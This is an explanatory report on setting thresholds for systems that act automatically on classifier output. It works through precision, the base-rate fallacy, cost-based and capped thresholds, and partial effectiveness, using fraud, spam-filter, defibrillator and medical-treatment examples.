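# Acting on a Classifier's Verdict Without Human Review: Wrongful Action, Residual Harm and Where to Set the Threshold

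## What does it mean for a system to act on a classifier's verdict by itself?

Automatic intervention is an action that a computer system takes on a classifier's output before any person has reviewed the case. A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as spam and legitimate mail, or hijacked and ordinary accounts. Mail providers, banks, social networks, makers of heart implants and AI companies all use automatic intervention. Some have more cases than people could read, while others deal with harm that can happen within seconds, before a person could respond. Every classifier makes mistakes, and without prior review, each mistake either affects someone who did nothing wrong or lets a harmful case through.

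### Scores, thresholds and the four outcomes

Most classifiers give each case a score rather than a yes or no, and whoever runs the system picks a threshold above which the system acts. In *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a Google machine learning lesson, a spam filter scores one email 0.99 and another 0.51. With a threshold of 0.5, both emails go to the spam folder. With a threshold of 0.95, only the first does. The threshold is a policy choice that can change while the classifier stays the same. Google warns against choosing 0.5 just because it looks natural, since spam may be rare, or losing a real email may be worse than receiving an unwanted one.

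In that lesson, a score of 0.75 means a 75% chance that the email is spam. This holds only if the classifier is well calibrated, meaning that its scores match actual frequencies, so that nine in ten cases scored 0.9 are harmful. Many scores are not probabilities. Microsoft rates incoming mail on a spam confidence scale, where 5 or 6 means spam and 7 to 9 means high-confidence spam. An implanted defibrillator, a device that monitors the heart and can shock it back into rhythm, relies largely on the heart rate. The decision requires *p*, the probability that the case is harmful given what the system knows, and a raw score may be a poor guide to it.

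Once the system has compared the score with the threshold, four outcomes are possible:

- The case is harmful and the system acts. This is a correct action, or true positive.
- The case is harmless and the system acts. This is a wrongful action, or false positive.
- The case is harmful and the system does nothing. This is a false negative, and the harm that follows is missed harm.
- The case is harmless and the system does nothing. This is a true negative, usually the commonest outcome by far and the one that nobody notices.

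Raising the threshold reduces correct and wrongful actions together and increases missed harm. Lowering it does the reverse.

"Positive" refers to whichever class a classifier is built to detect, which causes some confusion. *How to handle mistakes while using AI to block attacks* (Bursztein, 2018) discusses a classifier that decides whether to let someone back into a locked account. The positive class is the rightful owner, so a false positive lets a hacker in. In a system that detects harm and acts against it, a false positive is always a wrongful action.

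### Advising, acting with an undo, and acting for good

Two systems with the same classifier and threshold can treat people very differently, depending on what happens after a score crosses the threshold. In an advisory arrangement, the system raises a flag and waits for a person to approve any action, so it does not intervene automatically. In a reversible arrangement, the system acts at once and a person can undo the action later. In a final arrangement, the system acts and nobody can undo the action.

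The difference between advising and acting can be small, as malware removal shows. Defender for Endpoint, Microsoft's security software for company computers, can remove malicious files by itself, with an option to undo, or hold each removal until staff approve it. According to Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities*, an action that waits for approval lapses after seven days, and the software then treats it as rejected. So if nobody reviews the case, the file stays in place under the advisory setting but stays removed under the automatic one. When there are many cases, they commonly go unreviewed, and the default then determines what happens to the file.

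A single spam filtering product can cover the whole range. An administrator of Microsoft 365 can have the software tag a suspicious message, move it to the junk folder, quarantine it or silently delete it, attachments included. Only deletion is final immediately, but the other actions can become final with time. Quarantine lasts at most 30 days, after which no one can recover the message. Gmail also permanently deletes messages in the spam folder after 30 days, according to Google's *Gmail messages are missing*, so the filter's decision is in effect final for a recipient who does not check the folder in that time.

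An account suspension can be reversed, but that helps only if the person affected can reach someone able to reverse it. Sharma (2026), in *A Google account ban just went viral*, reports that Google's automated checks for hijacking disabled a developer's account in November 2026. Google restored it within a day and called the suspension a mistake. The developer had a direct line to someone at Google DeepMind and a post that millions of people saw, and Sharma notes that most people in his position have only the appeal form. TechRadar's *Meta deleted 20 years of one woman’s ‘digital memories’* reports a worse outcome for a woman whose case Meta's AI closed without letting her appeal.

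A defibrillator can hardly wait for a doctor's review, since it exists for the moments when no doctor is present, and its shock cannot be undone. *A Case of VF Misclassification Corrected by VF Therapy Assurance* describes a 58-year-old woman whose device had a threshold of 222 beats a minute for ventricular fibrillation, a rhythm that kills within minutes. She later developed atrial fibrillation, a much less dangerous disorder, and the device misclassified it. While charging for a shock, it delivered a burst of pacing pulses, which happened to end the episode. In *Implantable Cardioverter‐Defibrillators in Children*, however, a population-based study covering 14 years, 22% of the patients received inappropriate shocks.

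AI misuse filters are the newest case. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to its Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 models to detect things like requests for help with cyberattacks or dangerous biology. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the system either blocks a flagged request or answers it with a less capable model, which is known as fallback. The company calls these safeguards intentionally broad and acknowledges false positives. Users see a notice and can edit the message and try again, so the action is easy to recover from, although the same classifier also judges the second attempt. Some requests get no fallback, such as attempts to extract the internal reasoning of the Opus 5 models, which the system blocks outright according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

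### A million accounts

Suppose a payment company screens 1,000,000 accounts a month, of which 1,000 are fraudulent and 999,000 are harmless. The base rate, or share of harmful cases, is 1 in 1,000. The system suspends every account whose score crosses a threshold, which the company can set at one of three levels, from low (A) to high (C).

Each setting has a detection rate, the share of harmful cases on which the system acts, and a false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases on which it acts. At setting A, 90% of 1,000 harmful cases gives 900 correct suspensions, and 1% of 999,000 harmless cases gives 9,990 wrongful ones. Precision is the share of all interventions that are correct, here 900 out of 10,890.

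| Setting | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Correct suspensions | Wrongful suspensions | Fraudulent accounts missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 100 | about 8% |
| B | 70% | 0.1% | 700 | 999 | 300 | about 41% |
| C | 50% | 0.01% | 500 | about 100 | 500 | about 83% |

Setting A catches nine frauds in ten and suspends only one honest customer in a hundred, yet about eleven of every twelve suspensions hit an honest customer. Even at setting B, most suspensions are wrong. Going from C to B catches 200 more fraudulent accounts and adds about 900 wrongful suspensions, or four to five for each extra catch. Going from B to A catches another 200 and adds 8,991 wrongful suspensions, or about 45 for each extra catch. Whether either step is worth taking depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which the table doesn't show.

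Overall accuracy doesn't help in choosing between the two settings. Setting A gets 99.0% of accounts right and setting B gets 99.87%. A system that never suspended anybody would get 99.9% right, more than either setting, while stopping no fraud.

### Why a low false-positive rate can go with mostly wrong actions

The cause is the base rate. Harmless accounts outnumber fraudulent ones by 999 to 1, so a small fraction of the harmless group can easily be larger than nearly all of the harmful group. Bayes' theorem, the rule for turning a conditional probability around, puts this in a formula:

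precision = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

At setting A, the numerator is 0.001 × 0.9, or 0.0009. The second term of the denominator is 0.999 × 0.01, or 0.00999, about eleven times as large. When harmful cases are rare, precision exceeds one half only if the false-positive rate is below roughly the base rate times the detection rate. At setting A, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to below about 0.09%.

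Under the same formula, a false-positive rate alone is a poor guide to how often an intervention is wrong. If setting A is applied to a population in which 1 account in 10 is fraudulent, with the detection rate still 90% and the false-positive rate still 1%, the system makes 90,000 correct suspensions and 9,000 wrongful ones, so precision is 91%. If only 1 account in 100,000 is fraudulent, it makes 9 correct suspensions and about 10,000 wrongful ones. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the system wrongly acts on, but someone who wants to know whether a given suspension was deserved needs the share of suspensions that are wrongful. After the November 2026 ban, Google said that its protections produce false positives in rare cases. That is consistent with almost any precision, because errors that are rare among all accounts may still be common among suspended ones.

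People tend to overlook this, an error called the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson (1999) applied this idea to software that monitors computers for break-ins. He starts with a medical test that is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people, and a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having the disease.

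Axelsson's main example is a small site with a few dozen users, whose computers write 1,000,000 audit records a day. He assumes two intrusions a day, each touching ten records, which makes the base rate 2 in 100,000. If the detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on only 1 in 100,000 harmless events, 66% of alarms are real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, the figure is still 58%. But if the false-alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are real, even when the detector catches every intrusion. The share of alarms that are real therefore depends much more on the false-alarm rate than on the detection rate. A perfect detection rate is also easy to get with a rule so broad that it flags harmless events too, as Axelsson illustrates in a footnote.

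Axelsson acknowledges that the base rate in this example is an assumption, but his argument holds wherever harmful events are very rare. The 2000 journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, compared his requirement with published tests. Detectors that look for unusual behaviour had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high, while the best of those that match known attack patterns came close to meeting it. Erbacher's *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that the field still had no clear idea of what counts as a low false-alarm rate.

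Axelsson was writing about alarms that a security officer would read. He took studies of operators in power stations and mills to suggest that most people lose faith in a device long before half of its alarms are false, and then ignore it. Ignoring alarms is bad for security, but it protects innocent people from wrongful action. An automatic system keeps acting even at 2% precision, when 98 of every 100 actions are wrongful. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is costly when hackers are few, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless.

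Some operators therefore set a target for precision. Microsoft says it keeps precision at 99% or higher for automatic attack disruption, a feature that cuts computers off from the network and disables accounts during an attack. To meet that standard in the fraud example, a system that caught half of the fraud could make only about 5 wrongful suspensions a month. That is a false-positive rate of about 1 in 200,000, a twentieth of the rate at setting C.

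### Residual harm

Precision does not measure residual harm, which is all the harm that remains with the system running. Residual harm consists of missed harm, from cases on which the system did not act, and harm that its correct actions failed to prevent. Microsoft describes attack disruption as limiting an attack and giving staff time to deal with it fully, so an intruder may have copied files before the software cut off the first computer. Similarly, a fraudster may have moved some of the money before being suspended.

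The detection rate therefore overstates the protection. Suppose each fraudulent account would do one unit of harm if left alone, and suspension prevents 80% of it. With no system, the harm is 1,000 units. At setting A, the 100 missed accounts do 100 units of harm and the 900 suspended accounts still do 180, so the residual harm is 280 units. Setting A catches 90% of the fraud but removes only 72% of the harm. The residual harm is 440 units at setting B and 600 at setting C. These figures exclude the losses of wrongly suspended customers.

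## Where should the threshold sit when the two errors cost different amounts?

To weigh what the payment company's honest customers lose against the harm from fraud, we need two numbers: *C*, the cost of one wrongful action, and *H*, the harm one harmful case does if nothing is done. We can then calculate the best threshold, assuming for now that acting on a harmful case prevents all of its harm.

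Take a single account with probability *p* of being fraudulent. If the company leaves it alone, the expected loss is *pH*. If the company suspends it, the only possible loss comes from the account having been honest, which has probability 1 − *p* and costs *C*. Suspending is therefore better when

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*

Moving the terms in *p* to one side gives the threshold:

*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *H*)

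The threshold depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other. If a wrongful action and a missed case are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a wrongful action is nine times as bad as a missed case, the threshold is 90%. If a missed case is 99 times as bad as a wrongful action, the threshold is 1%, and the system should act even on cases that are almost 99% likely to be harmless.

The base rate does not appear in the formula because *p* already includes it, so the threshold on *p* does not need to be higher where fraud is rare. A threshold on a raw score has to be adjusted when the base rate changes, because the same score then corresponds to a different *p*.

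### Elkan's cost matrix

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, puts the problem in a more general form, with a separate cost for each of the four outcomes:

| | Harmless case | Harmful case |
|---|---|---|
| No action | *c*₀₀ | *c*₀₁ |
| Action | *c*₁₀ | *c*₁₁ |

The same reasoning as before gives the threshold:

(*c*₁₀ − *c*₀₀) ÷ (*c*₁₀ − *c*₀₀ + *c*₀₁ − *c*₁₁)

For the payment company, *c*₁₀ is *C*, *c*₀₁ is *H* and the other two are zero, so the formula reduces to the simpler one. A correct action has zero cost only if it is fully effective.

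Elkan sets two conditions for a reasonable cost matrix. Acting on a harmless case must cost more than leaving it alone, and leaving a harmful case alone must cost more than acting on it. If exactly one condition fails, a classifier is of no use, because the best policy is to always act (if the first fails) or never act (if the second fails).

Elkan also advises counting benefits instead of costs, measured from the decision-maker's position before the decision, because people who list costs tend to measure them from different starting points. His example is the cost matrix supplied with a widely used set of German credit data. In it, a bank's cost is 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 for either correct decision. But a refused applicant brings the bank the same cash flow whether or not he would have repaid, so in Elkan's view the two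 entries for refusal must be equal. He checks this by comparing two groups of four customers. In the first, each of the four outcomes happens once, and the bank ends up 4 worse off. In the second, all four customers borrow and repay, and the bank ends up 4 better off. The true difference between the groups is 8, but their total costs under the matrix differ by only 6.

The mistake does not change any decision in this example. Ling and Sheng (2008) point out in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* that adding a constant to one column of the matrix leaves every decision the same, and the German matrix differs from a correct one by such a constant. With either matrix, the bank should refuse anyone whose probability of default is above 1/6.

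Double counting does move the threshold. Suppose the payment company loses 200 in earnings when it suspends an honest customer. It could enter this as a cost of 200 for suspending the customer or as a gain of 200 for leaving the account alone. If it enters both, the two cells differ by 400 instead of 200. With *H* at 1,000, the threshold rises from 1/6 to 2/7, and the company lets through fraud it should have stopped.

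### The same rule in medicine

Doctors had the formula a quarter of a century earlier. In 1975 Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer asked how probable a disease must be before a doctor should treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Their answer, as Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, restate it, is to treat when the probability exceeds

1 ÷ (1 + *B*/*H*)

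In Pauker and Kassirer's expression, *B* is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, which corresponds to this report's *H*, the harm that a fully effective action prevents. Their *H* is the net harm of treating someone who does not have the disease, which corresponds to *C*. Substituting this report's letters gives *C* ÷ (*C* + *H*). If a treatment helps a sick patient ten times as much as it harms a healthy one, the doctor should treat at any probability of disease above 1 in 11, or about 9%.

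*B* is a net figure because people who are ill also suffer side effects. Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi, in *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, list this among the assumptions of the 1975 model, along with a single possible illness and a well-defined, effective treatment. The model also assumes that the doctor must decide using only what is already known. When a further test is available, there are two thresholds, one for testing and a higher one for treating without a test. Pauker and Kassirer derived both in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980).

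Doctors have not used the model much. According to Djulbegovic and colleagues, its thresholds have typically looked implausibly far from the ones doctors use in practice. One explanation is that people do not maximise expected value. Another is that patients may weigh the harms of treatment more heavily than its benefits, which the original model did not explicitly allow for.

A third explanation is a mistake in applying the model, which operators of automatic systems could easily make too. If doctors define a disease by the event that treatment should prevent, such as a second blood clot, they can count the chance of that event twice, once in the probability and again in the benefit. Suppose half of all hijacked accounts lose money, and those that do lose 2,000. *H* is then 1,000, the average loss, if *p* is the probability that an account is hijacked, but 2,000 if *p* is the probability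 that it will lose money. A company that multiplies the probability of losing money by 1,000 gets an expected harm half as large as it should be.

### The fraud example with costs

Suppose now that each fraudulent account does 1,000 in harm and each wrongful suspension costs 200. How to arrive at a figure like 200 is a difficult question of its own. The threshold is 200 ÷ 1,200, or 1/6. The table gives total monthly losses for the three settings described earlier. (Setting C and the cost *C* are unrelated.)

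| Setting | Loss from missed fraud | Loss from wrongful suspensions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100,000 | 1,998,000 | 2,098,000 |
| B | 300,000 | 199,800 | 499,800 |
| C | 500,000 | 19,980 | 519,980 |
| No system | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 |

Setting B is the cheapest. Setting A does more than twice as much damage as having no system at all.

The threshold of 1/6 leads to the same choice. Since one fraud does as much harm as five wrongful suspensions, lowering the threshold is worthwhile as long as each additional fraud caught adds fewer than five wrongful suspensions. Moving from C to B adds about 4.5 and moving from B to A adds about 45, so the company should stop at B. This comparison depends only on the suspensions that each move adds. At setting B, 41% of all suspensions are correct, but only 18% of those added by moving from C to B are. A precision target such as Microsoft's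 99% applies to the average, so an operator cannot use it to decide whether the least certain actions are worth taking.

Setting B is only 20,180 cheaper than setting C, so a small error in the estimated cost of a wrongful suspension could reverse the choice. With *H* fixed at 1,000, B is cheapest if a wrongful suspension costs between about 22 and 222. Below that range A is cheapest, and above it C is, until the cost passes about 5,000 and using no system is cheapest. The assumed cost of 200 is close to the top of B's range, and at 250 C would be cheaper than B by about 25,000. The choice of B over A is much more secure, because the true cost would have to be about a ninth of the estimate or less to reverse it.

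Comparing totals in this way does not require the scores to be true probabilities. Ling and Sheng describe a method that tries out thresholds on cases whose true class is known and keeps the one with the lowest total. It works as long as the scores rank cases in the right order. Elkan notes that naive Bayes, a simple method that treats each word of a message as separate evidence, tends to rank cases correctly but gives probabilities too close to 0 or 1. He recommends finding the threshold by experiment when this happens.

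The other common approach is to change the training data so that the classifier's usual threshold of one half gives the right decisions. For the payment company, that would mean training on only one in five of the honest accounts. Elkan worked out the general formula, then argued that such changes have little effect on standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods. He recommends training on the data as they are and applying the costs afterwards.

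### What happened to the filtered mail

Early research on spam filters shows how much the cost ratio depends on the action. In 1998, *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, by Sahami, Dumais and colleagues, described a naive Bayes filter that classified a message as junk only if its estimated probability of being junk was above 99.9%. The threshold was that high because losing a real message is usually much worse than seeing an unwanted one. Two years later, *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail*, by Androutsopoulos, Paliouras and colleagues, expressed that threshold as a cost ratio. If losing a legitimate message is λ times as bad as letting a spam message through, the threshold is λ ÷ (1 + λ), which is the same formula with λ standing for *C*/*H*. A threshold of 99.9% therefore means that losing one legitimate message is as bad as letting 999 spam messages through.

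They considered this reasonable if the filter deletes what it catches. But a filter could instead return the message to its sender and ask them to resend it to a private address, with a riddle to keep out spammers' software. A wrongly blocked message then makes extra work for the sender, and they put the ratio at 9. If the filter only labels messages, they judged the two errors about equally bad.

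To test all three cases, they used 2,412 messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. They divided the harm without a filter by the harm with one, so a result below 1 means the filter is worse than having no filter. The table shows the best results for naive Bayes.

| What happens to the message | Cost ratio | Threshold | Spam caught | Cost without filter ÷ cost with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
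| Labelled | 1 | 50% | 82% | 5.41 |
| Returned to sender | 9 | 90% | 78% | 3.82 |
| Deleted | 999 | 99.9% | 64% | 2.86 |

The last row is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers tried 14 versions of the filter, using between 50 and 700 words as evidence, and only the 300-word version beat having no filter when blocked mail was deleted. At a ratio of 999, one lost message outweighs all 481 spam messages in the test, so a filter is worth having only if it loses no legitimate messages. A companion paper by Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues, *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, concluded that the filter was not viable for deleting mail but made a stable positive contribution when senders could resend blocked messages. *An Experimental Comparison of Naive Bayesian and Keyword-Based Anti-Spam Filtering* (Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues, 2000) repeated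 the test with one person's mail and again found that filtering needed extra safeguards.

The ratios of 999, 9 and 1 were all judgements, and nobody had measured them. The 999 came from a threshold that Sahami and colleagues had chosen because it looked reasonable. The order of the three ratios is more convincing than their exact values.

Sahami and colleagues also ran their filter on a week of one user's mail. It removed 39 of 222 messages, and 3 of the 39 were legitimate. If the scores had been accurate probabilities, a 99.9% threshold would have produced at most about one mistake per thousand removals, so even in this small sample the scores appear to be far too high. If removing a legitimate message is 999 times as harmful as letting a spam message through, the three mistakes would do as much harm as 2,997 missed spam messages, and the filter stopped only 36. The researchers still thought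 such a system practical for commercial use, because one of the three was a forwarded spam message and the other two were news stories of little interest to the user.

### Costs that differ from case to case

Losing those three messages did their owner almost no harm, but losing a job offer would have done a great deal. A single ratio averages over such differences, so the system should take them into account when it can detect them in advance.

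Elkan's illustration is a bank deciding whether to refuse a card payment of *x* dollars. Approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank *x*, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of *x*. Refusing a legitimate payment costs $20 because it annoys the customer. Refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20, because it may prevent further fraud or lead to an arrest. With these figures, the bank should refuse when *p* exceeds

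(20 + 0.02*x*) ÷ (40 + 1.02*x*)

| Payment | Refuse if the probability of fraud is above |
|---|---|
| $10 | 40% |
| $100 | 15% |
| $1,000 | 3.8% |
| $10,000 | 2.1% |

So the bank should refuse a $10,000 payment that is 95% likely to be legitimate and approve a $10 payment that is 35% likely to be fraudulent. The threshold never falls below about 2%, because the income from a legitimate payment also grows with its size. If the two costs grew in proportion to each other, the threshold would be the same for payments of every size.

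Using the average instead can be expensive. Suppose two accounts each have a 10% chance of being fraudulent. Fraud would cost 100 on one and 10,000 on the other, and a wrongful suspension would cost 200 on either. A company with a fixed threshold of 1/6 (about 17%) leaves both alone and expects to lose 1,010. With separate thresholds of about 67% for the small account and 2% for the large one, it suspends only the large one and expects to lose 190.

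The costs of a new case are rarely more certain than its probability. Elkan (2001), in *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?*, presents work with Bianca Zadrozny on estimating both from data. Errors in the cost estimates then move the threshold, just as errors in the probability estimates change which cases cross it.

### Capping the false-positive rate

*On-line Supervised Spam Filter Evaluation* reports the share of legitimate mail misclassified and the share of spam misclassified separately, because the costs of these errors are hard to quantify and vary with the situation. The two figures are enough to describe a filter, but somebody still has to choose the threshold.

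Neyman-Pearson classification, which comes from statistical hypothesis testing, lets the operator set a threshold without stating how much worse one error is than the other. The operator caps the rate of one kind of error and then makes the other as rare as possible. If the cap is on the false-positive rate, the operator ranks cases from most to least suspicious and acts from the top down until acting on another case would exceed the cap. The ranking can use *p* or the likelihood ratio, which compares how common the evidence is among harmful and harmless cases. Rava and Gang (2026) note in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* that the two give the same decisions once the thresholds are adjusted.

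If we choose the lowest threshold at which the false-positive rate in a labelled sample is within the cap, the true rate can still exceed it. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated this method 1,000 times, with 1,000 cases each time and a cap of 5%. The true rate was within the cap in only about half of the runs. The rate in a sample differs a little by chance from the rate in the whole population, and the method leaves no margin for this. Cross-validation, which averages over several parts of the sample, did no better.

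Their remedy is to set aside some harmless cases that played no part in training the classifier, sort them by score and use one of those scores as the threshold. If there are *n* such cases and the system acts only above the *k*-th lowest score, the probability that the true rate exceeds a cap of α is at most

Σ (from *j* = *k* to *n*) of (*n* choose *j*) (1 − α)^*j* α^(*n*−*j*)

The operator takes the smallest *k* that brings this probability below a chosen risk, such as 5%. A stricter cap requires more data. By the same formula, even if the system acts only on scores above the highest one in the sample, the probability of breaking the cap can be as high as (1 − α)^*n*. Keeping that probability at 5% or less takes 59 harmless cases for a cap of 5%, about 3,000 for a cap of 0.1% and about 30,000 for a cap of 0.01%.

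### The costs behind a cap

An operator who sets a cap has still put a relative value on the two errors. Both methods act on every case above some value of *p*, so any cap corresponds to a threshold *t*, and running the cost formula backwards gives the ratio that would have led to the same threshold:

*C*/*H* = *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

A payment company that caps wrongful suspensions at 0.1% of honest customers will choose setting B. If a fraud does 1,000 in harm, that choice is right only if a wrongful suspension costs between 22 and 222. A cap of 1% leads to setting A and implies a cost below 22. *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning* (2021) also uses this link between caps and costs, solving problems with caps by converting them into problems with costs.

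The implied cost of a wrongful suspension changes with the base rate, even under the same cap. Suppose a wave of attacks raises the share of fraudulent accounts from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. The company stays at setting B, but that now makes sense only if a wrongful suspension costs between about 2,500 and 25,000. If the true cost is still 200, total losses are 30.2 million at setting B and 11.8 million at setting A. A company that followed the cost rule would move to A, and its honest customers would face ten times the risk of suspension.

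That may be a fault of the cap or its purpose, depending on why the operator set it. A cap is easiest to defend as a commitment to people who have done nothing wrong, since it limits their risk however much fraud other people commit. It also suits harms that nobody can quantify. *Tightening Control in Neyman--Pearson Linear Classification* (2026) gives the example of medical screening, where errors cause anxiety and pain. A cap can also apply to false negatives. For cancer diagnosis, Tong and colleagues cap the share of patients whom the test misses, and an operator facing a rare but catastrophic harm could do the same.

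The main objection is that capping one error does not limit the other. Rava and Gang show this with data on whether defendants went on to reoffend, where one error was capped at 25% and the other was well above that. A classifier that has to decide every case cannot keep both errors low when harmful and harmless cases look very alike.

The cost rule is the better choice when the losses are of the same kind, someone can estimate them, and the probabilities are reliable. Fraud losses and lost business meet the first two conditions fairly well. Unlike a single cap, the rule also adapts to changes in the base rate and to differences between cases. But because it compares totals, it allows any amount of harm to honest customers if the fraud prevented is worth more. A threshold calculated from a guessed *C* is also still a guess.

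An operator can also combine the two methods by choosing the cheapest setting within a cap. If the payment company promised to suspend no more than 0.05% of honest customers, it would need setting C instead of B. Total losses would rise by 20,180 a month and about 900 fewer honest customers would lose their accounts, so the promise would cost about 22 for each customer spared, on top of the 200 already counted.

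## How does the answer change when acting removes only part of the harm?

The threshold *C* ÷ (*C* + *H*) assumes that acting on a harmful case prevents all of its harm and has no other cost, which is rarely true. A suspended fraudster, for example, may open another account the next day. We therefore need two more numbers. Effectiveness, *e*, is the share of *H* that acting prevents, from 0 to 1. The side cost, *s*, is what the action itself costs when the case really is harmful, such as the staff time spent closing the account.

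If the payment company leaves an account alone, its expected loss is still *pH*. If it suspends the account, it loses *C* when the customer is honest, and (1 − *e*)*H* + *s* when the customer is a fraudster. Suspending is better when

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C* + *p*[(1 − *e*)*H* + *s*]

Some of the harm happens either way. Taking it off both sides leaves *p*(*eH* − *s*) > (1 − *p*)*C*, which gives the threshold:

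*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *eH* − *s*)

This holds only if *eH* is greater than *s*. Otherwise the system should never act, even on a case that is certainly harmful, because the loss from acting is at least as large as the harm it prevents. This would also break Elkan's second condition, which requires the cost matrix to assign a lower cost to acting on a harmful case than to leaving it alone.

With *C* at 200, *H* at 1,000 and no side cost, the threshold is 17% if suspension prevents all of the harm. It rises to 29% if suspension prevents half, 50% if it prevents a fifth and 67% if it prevents a tenth. Less effective actions therefore need stronger evidence if they harm innocent people just as much. A brief hold on transfers that prevents half of the fraud but reduces *C* to 20 has a threshold of about 4%.

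An operator needs to know only *eH* − *s*, not *e* and *s* separately. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* gives an example that assigns a loss of 95 to an undetected disease, 5 to an unneeded intervention and 15 to a disease that is detected and treated. The 15 combines the harm that treatment fails to prevent with the burden of the treatment itself. Treating a sick patient therefore reduces the loss by 80, and the threshold is 5 ÷ 85, or 5.9%. Leaving out the 15 would give 5%, which is a small error here because the treatment works well.

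### When the action harms everyone it touches

A preventive drug exposes everyone who takes it to its side effects, including people who would have fallen ill without it. In that case *s* equals *C* and the threshold simplifies to *C* ÷ *eH*, so halving the drug's effectiveness exactly doubles the threshold.

Djulbegovic and colleagues consider rivaroxaban, a drug that prevents blood clots, for patients who have already had one clot. In a trial lasting 6 to 12 months, 7.1% of patients on a placebo had another clot, against 1.3% of those on the drug, so the drug prevented about 81% of clots. They put the added risk of major bleeding at 4.8%. If a bleed is as bad as a clot, the drug is worth taking when the risk of another clot is above 0.048 ÷ 0.812, or 5.9%. The average patient in the placebo group was just above that threshold. If the drug had prevented only half of the clots, the threshold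 would have been 9.6%, and the average patient would have been better off without it. Most patients consider a bleed about three-quarters as bad as a clot, which lowers the 5.9% threshold to 4.4%.

*A decision-analytic approach to define poor prognosis patients* gives similar figures for hypothetical cancer treatments more aggressive than the standard one. A treatment that does harm of 5% and cuts the patient's risk by 40% is worth giving when the risk is above 12.5%. If it cuts the risk by only 30%, the threshold rises to 17%. A treatment that halves the risk but does harm of 20% has a threshold of 40%, because the much greater harm outweighs the greater effectiveness.

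### Treatments that may fail

So far *e* has been a fixed share of the harm, but many actions either work or fail. Felder and Mayrhofer (2022), in *Treatment Decisions*, add the possibility of failure to Pauker and Kassirer's medical threshold. In their model, the doctor faces a diagnostic risk that the patient is healthy and a therapeutic risk that the treatment fails.

Suppose treatment succeeds with probability *q*. Success brings a sick patient a gain of *g*, failure causes a loss of *f*, and treating a healthy patient costs *C*. A doctor who goes by expected values should treat when

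*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *qg* − (1 − *q*)*f*)

This is the general rule with *qg* in place of *eH* and (1 − *q*)*f* in place of *s*. If the gain from successful treatment is ten times the harm to a healthy patient and treatment never fails, the threshold is 1 in 11, as before. If treatment works only 60% of the time and a failure does half as much harm as a success does good, the threshold is 1 in 5. With the same harm from failure, nobody should have the treatment if it works less than a third of the time.

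Solving the same inequality for *q* shows how often a treatment has to work to be worth using at a given probability of illness. With these figures, a patient who is certainly ill should accept a treatment that works more than a third of the time. The treatment has to work more than 40% of the time if the probability of illness is 50%, and more than 60% of the time if it is 20%. Doctors who allow for the chance that treatment fails therefore have good reason to use higher thresholds than the 1975 model gives.

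Caution can favour either acting or waiting, depending on whether the diagnosis or the treatment is in doubt. Felder and Mayrhofer show that a risk-averse doctor treats at a lower probability of illness than a risk-neutral one, but demands a higher probability that the treatment will succeed. Sevim and Felder (2022), in *Decision Thresholds for Medical Tests Under Ambiguity Aversion*, explain that treating everyone when the diagnosis is in doubt brings the outcomes for sick and healthy patients closer together, whereas a treatment that may fail adds a gamble the patient could have avoided. People who dislike not knowing the success rate are also less willing to treat.

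An operator that only wants to minimise expected loss can use the average value of *e* when the exact value is unknown. The loss is linear in *e*, so an action that is equally likely to prevent 10% or 90% of the harm has the same threshold as one that always prevents 50%.

### The harm that no threshold can remove

Residual harm per screened case is

base rate × *H* × (1 − *e* × detection rate)

Without the system, the harm is the base rate times *H*. The system prevents a share *e* of the harm in each case it catches.

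The detection rate cannot exceed 100%, so residual harm can never fall below

base rate × *H* × (1 − *e*)

Lowering the threshold can bring residual harm closer to this floor but not below it. If suspension prevents half of the payment company's 1,000,000 in monthly fraud, at least 500,000 remains even if the company suspends every customer.

The table reworks the fraud example with *H* at 1,000, *C* at 200 and no side cost. Each figure is the residual harm plus the cost of wrongful suspensions.

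| Effectiveness | Setting A | Setting B | Setting C | No system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2,098,000 | 499,800 | 519,980 | 1,000,000 |
| 50% | 2,548,000 | 849,800 | 769,980 | 1,000,000 |
| 20% | 2,818,000 | 1,059,800 | 919,980 | 1,000,000 |

When a suspension removes only 50% of the harm, the best setting moves from B to C. Catching one more fraud is then worth only 2.5 wrongful suspensions instead of 5, and moving from C to B adds about 4.5 wrongful suspensions for each extra fraud caught. At 20%, setting B does more damage than having no system, while setting C still saves about 80,000.

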